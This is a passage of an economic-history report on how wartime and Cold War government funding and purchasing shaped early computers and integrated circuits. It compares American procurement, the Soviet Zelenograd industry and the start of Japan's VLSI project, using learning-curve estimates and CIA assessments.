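Wartime computing depended heavily on where the engineers worked. Philadelphia and Princeton were out of reach of enemy bombers. The Post Office team built Colossus in London, which was within reach, but Britain stayed unoccupied and its government gave codebreaking a high priority. Before the war, Polish codebreakers had built electromechanical machines to attack the German Enigma cipher. They shared their methods with Britain and France a few weeks before Germany invaded Poland, and the work continued abroad.

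Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, a programmable relay computer, in Berlin in 1941. Allied bombs destroyed it along with his earlier machines, and in 1945 he moved his next computer, the Z4, out of the city. The Z4 went into regular use only in 1950, in Zurich. *The First Computers* (Rojas and Hashagen) notes that Zuse later reconstructed the Z1 and Z3 for German museums. It also describes how only a small circle knew the design of Colossus for many years, so Britain made little use of its own advance even though it was on the winning side.

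Zuse's losses are not visible on the Kurzweil-Jurvetson chart, which plots the best machine in the world regardless of country. The line kept rising because Americans were building faster computers at the same time. It would have stalled only if every country able to build them had lost that ability at once, or if the only country able to build them had been under attack.

### How much came from learning

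The 6J6 is an example of a learning curve, in which unit cost falls as cumulative output grows. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described the pattern in 1936. Under his law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, about 20 percent for aircraft. If the growth in output causes the fall in cost, a government can make a product cheaper just by ordering a lot of it.

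The usual evidence cannot establish this, because lower costs also raise output. Suppose a product gets 10 percent cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to how many units are made. If each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by 1.5 percent, and sales grow by another 5 percent a year anyway, output grows by 20 percent a year while cost falls by 10. A simple learning curve fitted to these numbers implies that every doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 29 percent, although experience contributed nothing.

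Adding time to the calculation as a separate cause seldom helps. When output grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in an almost straight line over time, so the two are hard to tell apart. Chips are an extreme case because their output has risen with time for decades.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used American war production to get around both difficulties. Orders depended much more on the needs of the battlefield than on price. An Army review board remarked in 1943 that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Orders also rose and fell sharply, so experience no longer rose steadily with time. For example, output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and collapsed by the following spring, but the hours of labour in each car kept falling.

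Lafond and colleagues model a product's cost as c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at), where Z is cumulative output, t is time, b measures learning and a measures progress that comes with time alone. The monthly percentage fall in cost is then roughly a plus b times the percentage growth in Z. In their data on labour hours, cumulative output grew about 20 percent a month and b was 0.217, so learning cut hours by about 4.4 percent a month. The time trend accounted for another 2.2 percent. Lafond and colleagues repeated the analysis on two broader sets of military goods.

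| Data | Average fall per month | Share from time | Share from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

The overall split between learning and time is roughly even, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also reports "roughly similar proportions". The result for labour hours holds up best, but factories were also installing a lot of new machinery, which reduces labour hours even without learning. The contract-price result is fragile because the effect of learning disappears when each branch has its own time trend. The share from time also needs care because it covers everything that improved regardless of a product's own output. In those years,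 that included research and investment by a country whose defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

### What carries over to chips

Most wartime factories repeated a fixed design, whereas Moore's law requires a new manufacturing process every few years. Lafond and colleagues accept that this limits how far their result applies to products that go through successive designs. They also cite a study of DRAM memory chips by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, who found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. A government that buys chips in bulk can therefore expect chips made with the current process to get cheaper, but it has much less assurance that the next process will arrive sooner.

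The same limit seems to have applied to mechanical calculators. By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating devices by 1900 and about 910,000 by 1920, a hundredfold increase that spanned the First World War, but the cost of computing hardly changed. It fell quickly only after engineers switched to a different technology. They could switch to vacuum tubes in the 1940s because factories were already making them for radio and radar.

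In 1945 a university team or a government laboratory could build a leading computer from parts made mostly in its own country, but no laboratory can do that with a leading-edge chip today. TSMC's factories in Taiwan depend on Dutch lithography machines and on materials and equipment from Japan, the United States and elsewhere. Irwin and Klenow found that what firms learned by making DRAM spread strongly to firms in other countries, so a war that closed borders would cut off know-how as well as supplies.

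The American experience of the 1940s is thus a poor guide to a war that reached Taiwan. The United States spent heavily, kept its factories intact and had most of what it needed at home. Zuse's experience in Berlin is a closer comparison, but he was one inventor with a small firm, and other countries could continue without him. The later record is no better as a test. Nordhaus found it thought-provoking that the extraordinary gains since the 1970s came in "the world's most stable country".

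## American missile and Moon programmes as the first chip buyers

The United States, the stable country Nordhaus had in mind, was also preparing for war. After the first Soviet atomic bomb and the start of the Korean War in 1950, it built up a much larger permanent military, centred on nuclear weapons and air defence. The Cold War gave American electronics firms government customers like the Army, which had paid for ENIAC, and left their factories unharmed. Government agencies bought almost every integrated circuit that American firms sold in 1962 and 1963, and most of those sold in 1964 and 1965. How much these orders helped to start Moore's loop is disputed.

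### Military money and Bell's transistor

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first transistor in late 1947 with the company's own money. AT&T wanted an electronic replacement for the relays that switched telephone calls. Slomovic's RAND paper *Anteing Up* (1988) reports that Bell feared the armed forces would classify the device, so it told them about it only a week before the public announcement. They did not classify it, and the government moved at once to give Bell a development contract.

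The military then paid firms to learn how to make transistors in quantity. By 1953 the Department of Defense was funding pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). In 1956 the Army Signal Corps committed another $14 million to twelve firms. The Army paid for the engineering, and the firms paid for equipment and factory space.

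The American armed forces urgently wanted semiconductors because vacuum tubes were unreliable. A 1952 study found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of its tubes, and the Air Force also wanted smaller and lighter parts. In the middle and late 1950s the armed forces paid about twice as much for a semiconductor device as private buyers did, partly because military parts had to survive heat, cold and radiation.

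Those demands gave newcomers an opening. Silicon tolerates heat better than germanium, the material of the first transistors, and in 1954 Texas Instruments began selling a silicon transistor. It cost $23.95, compared with $3.56 for a germanium one, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. The military bought it for radar and missiles, and no other firm made one for three years. By 1960 the federal government was buying 48 percent, by value, of all the semiconductor devices that American firms shipped.

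Antitrust law helped newcomers too. In 1949 the Department of Justice sued AT&T, and while the case was pending the company avoided anything that might draw attention to its market power, such as high patent fees. At a symposium in September 1951, Bell explained the transistor to 139 people from industry, 121 from the armed forces and 41 from universities, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. A second symposium in 1952 taught production methods to firms that had paid a $25,000 licence fee, although much of it covered a type of transistor that soon became obsolete.

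AT&T settled the case in 1956 by signing a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that restricted it to telecommunications. The decree also obliged AT&T to license its semiconductor patents, as it was already doing, to anyone at nominal rates. In return AT&T asked to use its licensees' patents, which gave it access to almost every important advance in the industry. Langlois (2019), in *Computers and Semiconductors*, adds that AT&T saw a benefit in sharing because it expected other firms to improve a device it needed for its own telephone network.

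### Research contracts that missed the chip

By the late 1950s large electronic systems needed so many transistors that joining them had become a major expense, and a single bad joint could stop the whole system. Each of the armed services paid for its own solution. The Navy had spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Project Tinkertoy, which automated the assembly of miniature circuits. It worked, but by the time it ended, new ways of making transistors had overtaken it. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mostly at RCA, on modules that each held one tiny component. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", in which a solid piece of material would do the work of a circuit without having parts that matched the circuit's individual components.

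None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Kilby demonstrated his first working circuit in August 1958 without government money, although he and his employer, Texas Instruments, knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. The Air Force then gave the company a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits for particular functions. A 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted by Slomovic, concluded that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" had come directly from defence projects.

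The government had guessed wrong at least three times about which approach would work, but the failed programmes may still have been useful, because private firms learned from them that a large customer was waiting. Mowery compares the prospect of a big military order to a prize. The firm pays for the research and recovers its money only if the product meets the specification, so the government does not need to guess in advance which approach will work.

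### Apollo and Minuteman II

Working chips still had almost no buyers. In 1960 IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, but it decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers and built its own hybrid circuits, which combine tiny separate parts on one base.

Two government decisions moved chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, which would help steer astronauts to the Moon, would use them. Fairchild was the supplier, as FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) recounts. Shortly afterwards the Air Force chose chips for the guidance system of Minuteman II, an intercontinental nuclear missile. *The Fab*, an unsigned online history and so a weak source, dates the main order to the autumn of 1962. Texas Instruments then won a contract to design and produce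 22 custom chips for the missile's D-37 computer and supply them to the contractor Autonetics.

Both programmes valued reliability highly, because a missile has to stand ready for years and a crew could not count on repairing a computer on the way to the Moon. If a guidance computer has 10,000 soldered joints, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any hour, a joint will fail about once every 100 hours. Moving nine-tenths of those connections inside chips, where printed metal replaces solder and seldom breaks, raises the average time between failures to about 1,000 hours.

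Weight also mattered, because a rocket must lift its own electronics. Even an expensive chip cost little compared with a missile or a lunar flight. FedTech quotes the historian Leslie Berlin as saying that the Department of Defense "was willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit".

MIT designed the Apollo computer and bought the chips on NASA's behalf. The best-known prices for these orders have no clear source. A passage that a user reposted in the forum thread *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy* gives $1,000 a chip for the first order, $15 in 1963, when MIT was buying 3,000 at a time, and $1.58 in 1969. The $1,000 price may be for a handful of samples, so the fall from it exaggerates how much cheaper production became. The fall from $15 is more plausible because it roughly matches the industry-wide trend.

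### The government's share of sales

The economist John Tilton published the standard figures for early chip sales in 1971, and later historians have often reprinted them. The table below uses the version in Slomovic, in which the government's shares for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates. The last column is based on a November 1965 chart in Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), which showed the average price falling from $20 in 1963 to a projected $1 in 1970. The column assumes a steady fall between those two points, which is 35 percent a year.

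| Year | US chip shipments ($ million) | To the government ($ million) | Government share | To everyone else ($ million) | Approximate average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 | no figure |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 | $20.00 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 | $13.00 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 | $8.50 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 | $5.50 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 | $3.60 |
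| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 | $2.35 |

The figures for the government's early share of sales are widely used but uncertain. Mowery reprints another set of figures that gives the same total sales for 1965 but puts the government's share at 55 percent. The trade magazine Elektronik (1970) put American sales in 1968 above $364 million. If that total and Tilton's figure for government purchases are both right, the government's share that year was about 32 percent. All the sources show the same trend. Government purchases rose every year, but civilian purchases rose much faster and overtook them around 1966 or 1967.

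Moore made his projection in the middle of this period, so its annual doubling was largely the pace of an industry that sold mostly to the government.

### How volume lowered the price

A chipmaker pays for every chip it starts to make but can sell only those that work, so experience can lower the cost of each good chip by raising the yield. Slomovic reprints typical yields for each stage of manufacture. For a new product, 70 percent of the wafers survive processing, 20 percent of the chips on them pass the first electrical test, 85 percent of those survive assembly, and 75 percent of the assembled chips pass the final test. That leaves about 9 good chips from every 100. For a mature product the four figures are 80, 40, 90 and 90 percent, which leave about 26. If a batch costs the same in both cases, a good chip from the mature line costs about a third as much.

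The two examples are different circuits, a memory chip and a simple logic chip, so the comparison only illustrates the range. It does show that the savings come from the yield at the first test, which doubles. That yield depends on how many defects the process leaves on the wafer. Engineers find the causes of defects by running batches and examining the failures, so a large order provides both the income and the evidence they need.

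Government agencies also sped up this process by making progress payments, which gave suppliers cash before delivery, and by testing parts strictly and telling suppliers what was wrong. They also required a second source, another American firm that could make an identical part, in case the first ran into trouble. Suppliers therefore had to give a competitor their designs and enough of their production methods to copy the chip. New firms had reason to agree, because buyers were more likely to trust their products if a larger company could make them too.

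Tilton estimated that the production cost of these early devices fell 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. As a rough check, dividing sales by price in the table gives about 800,000 chips in 1963 and about 130 million in 1968. From the end of 1963 to the end of 1968, cumulative output grew about 250-fold, or eight doublings, while the average price fell by a factor of 8.5. That is 23 or 24 percent per doubling, within Tilton's range. Chips also held more components each year, so the price per component fell faster.

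Such a fit cannot show that volume caused the fall in price, for the reason Lafond and colleagues gave about learning curves in general. Government orders are better evidence than ordinary sales because they depended more on missile and space schedules than on chip prices. In at least the first two or three years, the orders were unlikely to be a response to cheaper chips.

### Research money and orders went to different firms

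Federal agencies paid for nearly a quarter of the American semiconductor industry's research and development in the late 1950s, and most of that money went to established makers of vacuum tubes and other components. In 1959, newer semiconductor firms, including Texas Instruments, Transitron, Fairchild and the company founded by the transistor's co-inventor William Shockley, received only 22 percent of federal research contracts but made 63 percent of semiconductor sales. The government bought far more from these firms than one would expect from their research funding, because its purchasing officers cared mainly about who could deliver.

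Most of the companies that received the research money lost the market. Slomovic's list of the ten leading American transistor makers of 1955 includes General Electric, Sylvania, Westinghouse and Philco. By 1975 only Texas Instruments, Motorola and RCA from that list were among the ten leading makers of integrated circuits. Langlois notes that semiconductors were a small division in the old electronics companies and got little attention from top managers, while they dominated strategy at Fairchild and Texas Instruments. He writes that scholars essentially all agree that procurement did more for the industry than research contracts did.

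The British engineer G.W.A. Dummer described a solid circuit without connecting wires in 1952, six years before Kilby built an integrated circuit. But European defence ministries gave most of their orders and research funds to established suppliers, and a larger share of their research money went to government and university laboratories than in the United States. Britain was also withdrawing from missile and space projects in the late 1950s, just as the American programmes grew. No European firm matched the American lead in the early market. This supports the view that American procurement helped the early chip industry, though Europe also differed in other ways, including a smaller computer industry.

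In computers, research money mattered more. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study by the National Research Council, part of the American scientific academies, credits the federal government with a major role in launching the computer revolution and with financing most of the country's early digital computers. Between 1949 and 1959, federal money paid for 59 percent of computer research at seven large companies, including IBM and AT&T. For IBM alone, the share in 1963 was 35 percent, according to a council figure cited in *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019).

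Government orders mattered for computers too. IBM decided to put its 650 computer into full production partly because it expected the government to buy 50 of a forecast 250. It eventually sold 1,800 in total. Computer makers became the largest civilian buyers of chips, and by 1969 they accounted for 44 percent of sales, compared with the government's 36 percent. So the private demand that replaced the government's came largely from an industry the government had also helped to build.

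### The case against a decisive role

Opponents of this account begin with the planar process, which Langlois considers a more important breakthrough than the integrated circuit. Eight engineers, Moore and Noyce among them, left Shockley's company in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor with backing from the entrepreneur Sherman Fairchild. One of them, Jean Hoerni, found a way to build a transistor in layers on a flat surface. Fairchild could then replace the clumsy wires of earlier designs with metal deposited directly on the silicon, and Noyce used the same metal to connect several transistors on one chip. Every later chip descends from this method, which Fairchild developed without a research grant.

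That argument is stronger against research grants than against purchases. Langlois says that firms made the major transistor breakthroughs privately, but with the military and other markets in mind. Demand for transistors jumped in 1958, when the Air Force decided to rely on semiconductors for the first Minuteman missile. Fairchild's founders risked private money in a market where the government bought more than a third of the output.

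Critics also cite Noyce's pricing. In May 1964 Fairchild cut the price of some chips from $25 to $5 to attract industrial customers. Electronics (1964) quoted Noyce as saying that the industry had too many firms and that "the time has come to put up or shut up". Motorola said that Fairchild's cut came about a month before its own. That year Scientific Data Systems, a small company, shipped the first commercial computer that used integrated circuits. These private firms were opening a civilian market while the government still bought most of the output.

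Texas Instruments and Hughes Aircraft said that Fairchild was dumping cheap chips that could not meet government specifications. Fairchild replied that these chips matched the military versions except that they worked over a narrower range of temperatures, from 15 to 55 degrees. A chip with that limit would have failed a military test, so the two accounts partly agree. If the rivals were right, industrial customers got cheap chips partly because missile and space orders had already filled the production lines. But Noyce still chose to court those customers, when Fairchild could have settled for military profits and thrown the weaker chips away.

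Finally, the trend continued as the government's share of purchases shrank. By 1978 the government bought about 10 percent of American integrated circuits, and its own systems often used older technology than civilian products did. In 1980 the Department of Defense began a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, which was planned to last six years and cost a little over $200 million. It lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million, and Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives. Intel refused to take part and developed the 486, which had more than a million transistors, for the commercial market.

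This is good evidence that Moore's law did not need government buyers after the early 1970s, but they may still have been essential at the start. Slomovic quotes Richard Levin, an economist who studied early policy toward the industry, as calling the contribution of public policy "modest, but nevertheless of considerable significance" compared with its role in farming and aviation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* calls the federal role in creating the industry central. These judgments conflict less than they appear to, because Levin was comparing whole industries, while the Research Service was describing how this one began.

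### Without these buyers

The table and the learning rate give a rough idea of how much time the government's orders saved. Suppose that civilian customers would have bought the same chips without those orders, and that the price depended only on how many chips the industry had made. Civilian buyers had bought about three million chips by the end of 1965, a total the whole industry had reached by the autumn of 1964. Without the government, prices at that point would have been a little over a year behind. By the end of 1968 the gap would have shrunk to about nine months, because civilian sales had become so large.

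The first assumption makes the delay too short. Civilian customers bought chips in 1965 because prices had already fallen, and government orders were part of the reason. At $20 or more a chip, few would have bought any, and production would have grown slowly from a tiny base.

Other considerations suggest a shorter delay. Lafond and colleagues attributed only about half of the wartime fall in costs to experience and the rest to the passage of time. If chips were similar, they would have become cheaper even with fewer orders. Military buyers also paid more per chip, so their share of units was smaller than their share of spending. Fairchild could also have priced chips low to win volume in 1962, as it did in 1964. It is hardest to judge whether it would have done so without military income. Fairchild had a wealthy backer, but IBM, its most important potential customer, had chosen another technology.

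On this evidence, chip production would most likely have started later without the missile and Moon programmes, perhaps by several years. A complete failure is much less likely. Transistor makers already had the planar process, which made ordinary transistors cheaper whether or not anyone wanted chips. Computer makers, like the Air Force, had too many joints in their equipment, and their machines were growing. Hybrid circuits would have been enough for a time, but the number of connections would then have pushed them towards chips.

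Whether the trend would also have run more slowly after a late start depends more on how the government bought chips than on how many it bought. Its purchasing officers took products from untried firms and made suppliers share their methods, while the antitrust settlement opened Bell's patents. Mowery credits this mixture with creating an industry in which many competing firms tried different technical approaches and weak firms soon failed. An American industry of a few large electronics companies, each protecting its own patents, might have reached the same chips years later, though the length of the delay can't be estimated from 1960s figures.

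## The Soviet chip industry: state money without an open market

The Soviet Union also treated chips as a defence priority, and no major war reached its territory after 1945. Unlike the American industry, its chip industry lacked a large civilian market and free access to other countries' equipment. It is therefore a useful test of what state money can do without those conditions, and its chips stayed years behind American ones.

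### Zelenograd and the ministry

Soviet engineers started on chips early. Pulsar, a Moscow research institute, began work on planar silicon devices in 1959 or 1960, soon after Fairchild developed the method, and a plant in Riga began supplying a germanium chip in 1962. These dates come from *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, a history by Malashevich and Malashevich, one at a Zelenograd chipmaker and the other at the technical university there.

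In 1961 Alexander Shokin, an engineer who had worked on radar since 1943, took charge of a new State Committee for Electronic Technology. He ran the electronics industry for almost 25 years. His son, also called Alexander, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alexander Shokin* (2013) that the main aim at first was military, above all radar for aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles.

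Shokin wanted one centre where research institutes and pilot plants would solve every problem of chipmaking, from pure materials to production machines. He found a site in a satellite town near Moscow, under construction since 1958, where planners had intended to put a ball-bearing plant and a sewing factory. To win over the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, Shokin arranged for him to visit a Leningrad design bureau in May 1962 and see a tiny radio and a small control computer. That August the Communist Party and the government signed the founding decree, which provided for five institutes and three pilot plants. The town took the name Zelenograd in 1963. By early 1971 the centre employed 12,800 people, and in 1976 it became the core of a group of 39 enterprises in several cities with almost 80,000 employees.

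The head of the Leningrad bureau, Filipp Staros, was really Alfred Sarant, an American engineer. He and his colleague Joel Barr had left the United States after a warning that the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were about to be arrested. Asia Times credits the two men with the proposal that Khrushchev took up. Malashevich and Malashevich reject this and report that Staros rarely came to Zelenograd and lost his post as deputy director in 1964. In both accounts, the project went ahead because one leader approved it.

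Shokin's committee at first directed research but not factories. In 1965 it became a ministry and took over the plants, so one organisation designed and made the country's chips, along with its vacuum tubes and resistors. It later took the lead on microcomputers, while other ministries were responsible for larger computers. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reported that 30 ministries had some part in developing and producing personal computers. A ministry told each factory what to make and how much, and the state usually set its prices and wages. Soviet buyers generally had to take what they were given, whereas the Pentagon, the main buyer of American chips in the early 1960s, could turn to a rival if a supplier failed.

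### Copying a moving target

Much of the ministry's work was reproducing American chips. CPU Shack (2025), a website on the history of processors, quotes the historian Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which Shokin shows engineers a Texas Instruments chip under a microscope, tells them to copy it "one-for-one" and gives them three months.

Soviet engineers could rarely copy American chips exactly. Malashevich and Malashevich explain that Soviet materials and equipment were different, so engineers often built a chip that did the same job in another way, and sometimes designed their own. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) similarly judged that most Soviet microprocessors followed American models but that engineers had adapted the designs to Soviet processes. It also cited one chip that an American firm had examined in 1978 as evidence that Soviet engineers could design a processor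 themselves.

The computer industry made the same choice in 1967, when the government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360. The historian Anne Fitzpatrick, cited in a thesis by Cappiello, calls this the "Make-or-Take" decision, a choice between struggling on with Soviet methods of mass production and buying foreign technology. Copying the System/360 took longer than IBM had needed to develop it.

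Copying saves a country from paying for ideas that fail, but it also sets a minimum delay. Engineers cannot start until they have obtained the original chip. They must then work out its circuits, adapt them to their own process and get a pilot line running. In 1987 the CIA estimated that adapting an American chip and reaching pilot production took a minimum of just over three years.

If the number of components on the best American chip doubles every T years and the Soviet copy arrives L years late, the best American chip has 2^(L/T) times as many components as the latest copy. With a two-year doubling and a three-year delay, the ratio is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and it stays the same as long as the delay does. When the American chip has 100,000 components, the copy has about 35,000. Six years later both have eight times as many, 800,000 and about 283,000, and the copy is still three years behind.

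To close that gap within ten years, the copier would have to make thirteen years of progress, doubling about every 18 months while the leader takes 24. It cannot do this by copying, because there is nothing more advanced to copy. The delay is also likely to grow as chips become more complex, since there are more connections to trace and more processing steps to reproduce. If the delay rises from three years to five, the ratio doubles to about 5.7.

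Late chips were also poor value. At the rate Flamm found up to 1985, a memory chip's price fell by five-sixths in three years. A Soviet copy therefore had to compete with an original that had become much cheaper since its launch. RANE (2015), a risk-analysis company, says more generally that the lag made the Soviet Union pay more to produce chips that were usually worse.

### How far behind

Malashevich and Malashevich judge that Zelenograd's products matched the world level in its first years and fell behind later. Both authors have a stake in the question, and a few good products from pilot plants would not show that Soviet factories could make them in quantity. American intelligence put the overall gap in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and at four to six by the mid-1980s.

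The CIA's more detailed estimates separate a chip's first appearance from the ability to make it in volume. The last row of the table comes from a CIA conference report, *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, and covers a wider field that includes computers and software.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors, by first delivery | 4–6 years |
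| CIA, 1985 | Memory chips, by first delivery | 3–5 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Memory chips, counting volume and quality | at least several years more |
| CIA, 1987 | A copied chip in pilot production | more than 3 years |
| CIA, 1987 | Chips in series production | at least 3–4 years |
| CIA, 1987 | Information technology in general | 5–10 years or more |

If the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a lag of four to six years means that the American chip has four to eight times as many components. Individual copies had similar lags. The Soviet version of an AMD processor came six years after the original, and the Soviet version of a Motorola processor came seven years after.

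American and Japanese firms were producing 256-kilobit memory chips by late 1984. Soviet plants had begun series production of chips that size by the summer of 1987, but they were still struggling with low yields on the previous generation, which held a quarter as much.

The CIA's estimates are rough. Its analysts were studying a secretive rival through Soviet catalogues, published articles and a few samples, and they had to use some judgement in matching Soviet chips to American ones. The dates also overstate the military lag in one respect, because Soviet weapon designers often used new chips while they were still prototypes, whereas American designers usually waited for full production.

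### The embargo

The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the 17-member Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a forerunner of today's controls on chip exports to China. Malashevich and Malashevich describe a 250-page CoCom document covering measuring equipment, materials and precision machines as well as chips and computers. American, European and Japanese firms competed but also bought from one another, while Soviet industry had to make nearly everything itself. Malashevich and Malashevich add that Soviet agents obtained goods abroad in tiny quantities, enough only to examine.

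American intelligence, however, counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired by the early 1980s despite the embargo, and concluded that this equipment had done much to narrow the gap since the mid-1970s. According to Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, the CIA made sure that many of the American chips that reached Zelenograd were faulty. Officials who wanted stricter controls had reason to stress the smuggling, and Zelenograd's veterans have reason to stress the embargo.

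If foreign machines did narrow the gap, their absence must have helped cause it. The CIA also cited an estimate that Soviet factories would have produced about ten times as much with American processes and equipment. That estimate does not separate the effect of the machines from that of the people and organisations that ran them.

A Japanese firm built a complete plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data in magnetic film on wires. It handed over the plant in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period. The CIA was told that the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese firm itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, so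 the Soviet Union had bought a technology that was already being phased out.

The timing also counts against the embargo as the main cause, because CoCom was already restricting exports when, by the Malashevich account, Zelenograd's early products matched the world's. The restrictions can explain a later decline only if they did more harm over time. This is plausible, because each generation of chips needed more specialised machines, and a country that makes all of them itself must keep up in dozens of industries at once. If so, state money might be enough for a country that can buy from the world's best suppliers, but a country cut off from them would need far more.

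### Quotas and secrecy

Soviet managers had good reasons to avoid new products. A factory's bonuses depended mainly on meeting monthly output quotas, and planners usually set each year's quota a little above the previous year's output, so a manager who far exceeded the quota faced a harder one the next year. At the American yields Slomovic reports, a factory that switched from a mature chip to a new one would at first deliver about two-thirds fewer good chips for the same work. An American firm could charge more for the new chip until yields improved, but a Soviet factory could not set its own price.

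Soviet chip makers had little reason to care how well their chips worked after leaving the factory, because buyers took what they could get and a plant with unsold stock did not go bankrupt. Design institutes and factories were often separate organisations, so engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the machines that would make it. A CIA comparison found that American managers spent much of their day on market and technical information, while Soviet managers spent theirs trying to secure materials, equipment and labour.

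On this account, a state can pay for a leading chip industry if it buys from competing suppliers and lets the bad ones fail, as American purchasing officers did in the 1960s. With more money, Soviet factories would mostly have made more of the same chips. In the mid-1980s General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev invested heavily in technology and gave enterprises some freedom. In 1987 the CIA expected the investment to bring some improvement but thought it was too soon to judge the enterprise reforms.

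Secrecy made these problems worse. Officials compartmentalized technical information, especially when it had military uses, so groups unknowingly repeated one another's work. Some officials also feared that widespread computers would loosen the state's control of information. American military work was secret too, but the armed forces pushed their chip suppliers to share designs. Nobody has measured the effect of Soviet secrecy. It probably slowed progress without setting its limit, since groups that duplicated work could still solve the problem.

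### The missing market

Miller told Freethink that the civilian market was critical because chipmaking depends on enormous scale, which pays for more research. A market research firm estimated that companies outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, which would be between 60,000 and 600,000 chips.

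Low volume also meant less learning. If Soviet plants had made a hundredth as many chips in total, they would have been between six and seven doublings of output behind. At the learning rate Tilton estimated for early American chips, each chip would have cost them roughly four to eleven times as much. The extra cost would be smaller, but still large, if experience caused only about half of the fall in cost, as in Lafond and colleagues' wartime data.

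However, Soviet users did want computers. The CIA thought that priority military and civilian projects had enough of them and that everyone else faced shortages and delays. In a market economy, a shortage raises prices and draws in new producers, whose sales pay for the next generation. Under central planning, Soviet users could not outbid the military or take their money to another supplier, so their demand brought chipmakers no income. The lack of a civilian market and the bad incentives of the quota system were therefore largely the same problem.

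Of these explanations, this one gives the strongest reason to doubt that state money could have been enough. To replace the civilian market, the Soviet government would have had to buy and find uses for tens of millions of microprocessors a year, far more than any army needed. American government orders could start an industry in 1963 because they were large compared with its output. Twenty years later, military orders alone were far too small to keep a chip industry at the leading edge.

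Central planning and the lack of an open market fit the evidence best. They explain why Soviet engineers could reproduce most chips within a few years but factories could not make them cheaply or in quantity, and why a factory imported whole from Japan did so badly. The embargo probably added years to the lag, particularly as equipment grew more complex. Because all these conditions applied at once, no one can say how many years each added.

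Soviet chips stayed a few years behind American ones, and because the lag did not grow, they were improving at close to the same pace. But American firms and their customers set that pace. If American progress had stopped in 1985, Soviet engineers could have caught up within several years by copying, but would then have had to choose the next step themselves.

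## Japan's VLSI project and America's Sematech

Unlike the Soviet government, which ran its chip industry as a ministry, Japan's government worked with private companies that competed at home and sold abroad. In 1976 it brought five of them together in the VLSI project. Japanese firms then took the lead in memory chips, and the United States responded with a trade agreement in 1986 and a research consortium, Sematech, in 1987. The public money in both countries went to industries that already had large commercial markets, so it could not create an early market as American missile orders had in 1963. At most it could speed up progress already under way or change which country benefited.

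### Five rivals in one laboratory

VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, the industry's term for chips with a great many components. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry sponsored the project. *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, lists the members as Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, and puts spending over the first four years at about 70 billion yen. The government paid 29 billion yen of that in subsidies, or roughly $120 million at the exchange rates of the time. The ministry's successor, METI, gives the same subsidy and a total of 73 billion yen, so the state's share was about 40 percent. Another account from the museum mentions an investment of 110 billion yen, which would lower the state's share to about a quarter.

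The five firms sent researchers to a joint laboratory, where they worked with staff from the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory. The project covered only subjects on which the firms agreed not to compete. All of them needed to print finer patterns, whatever chips they meant to sell, so they could share that research and still compete on products.

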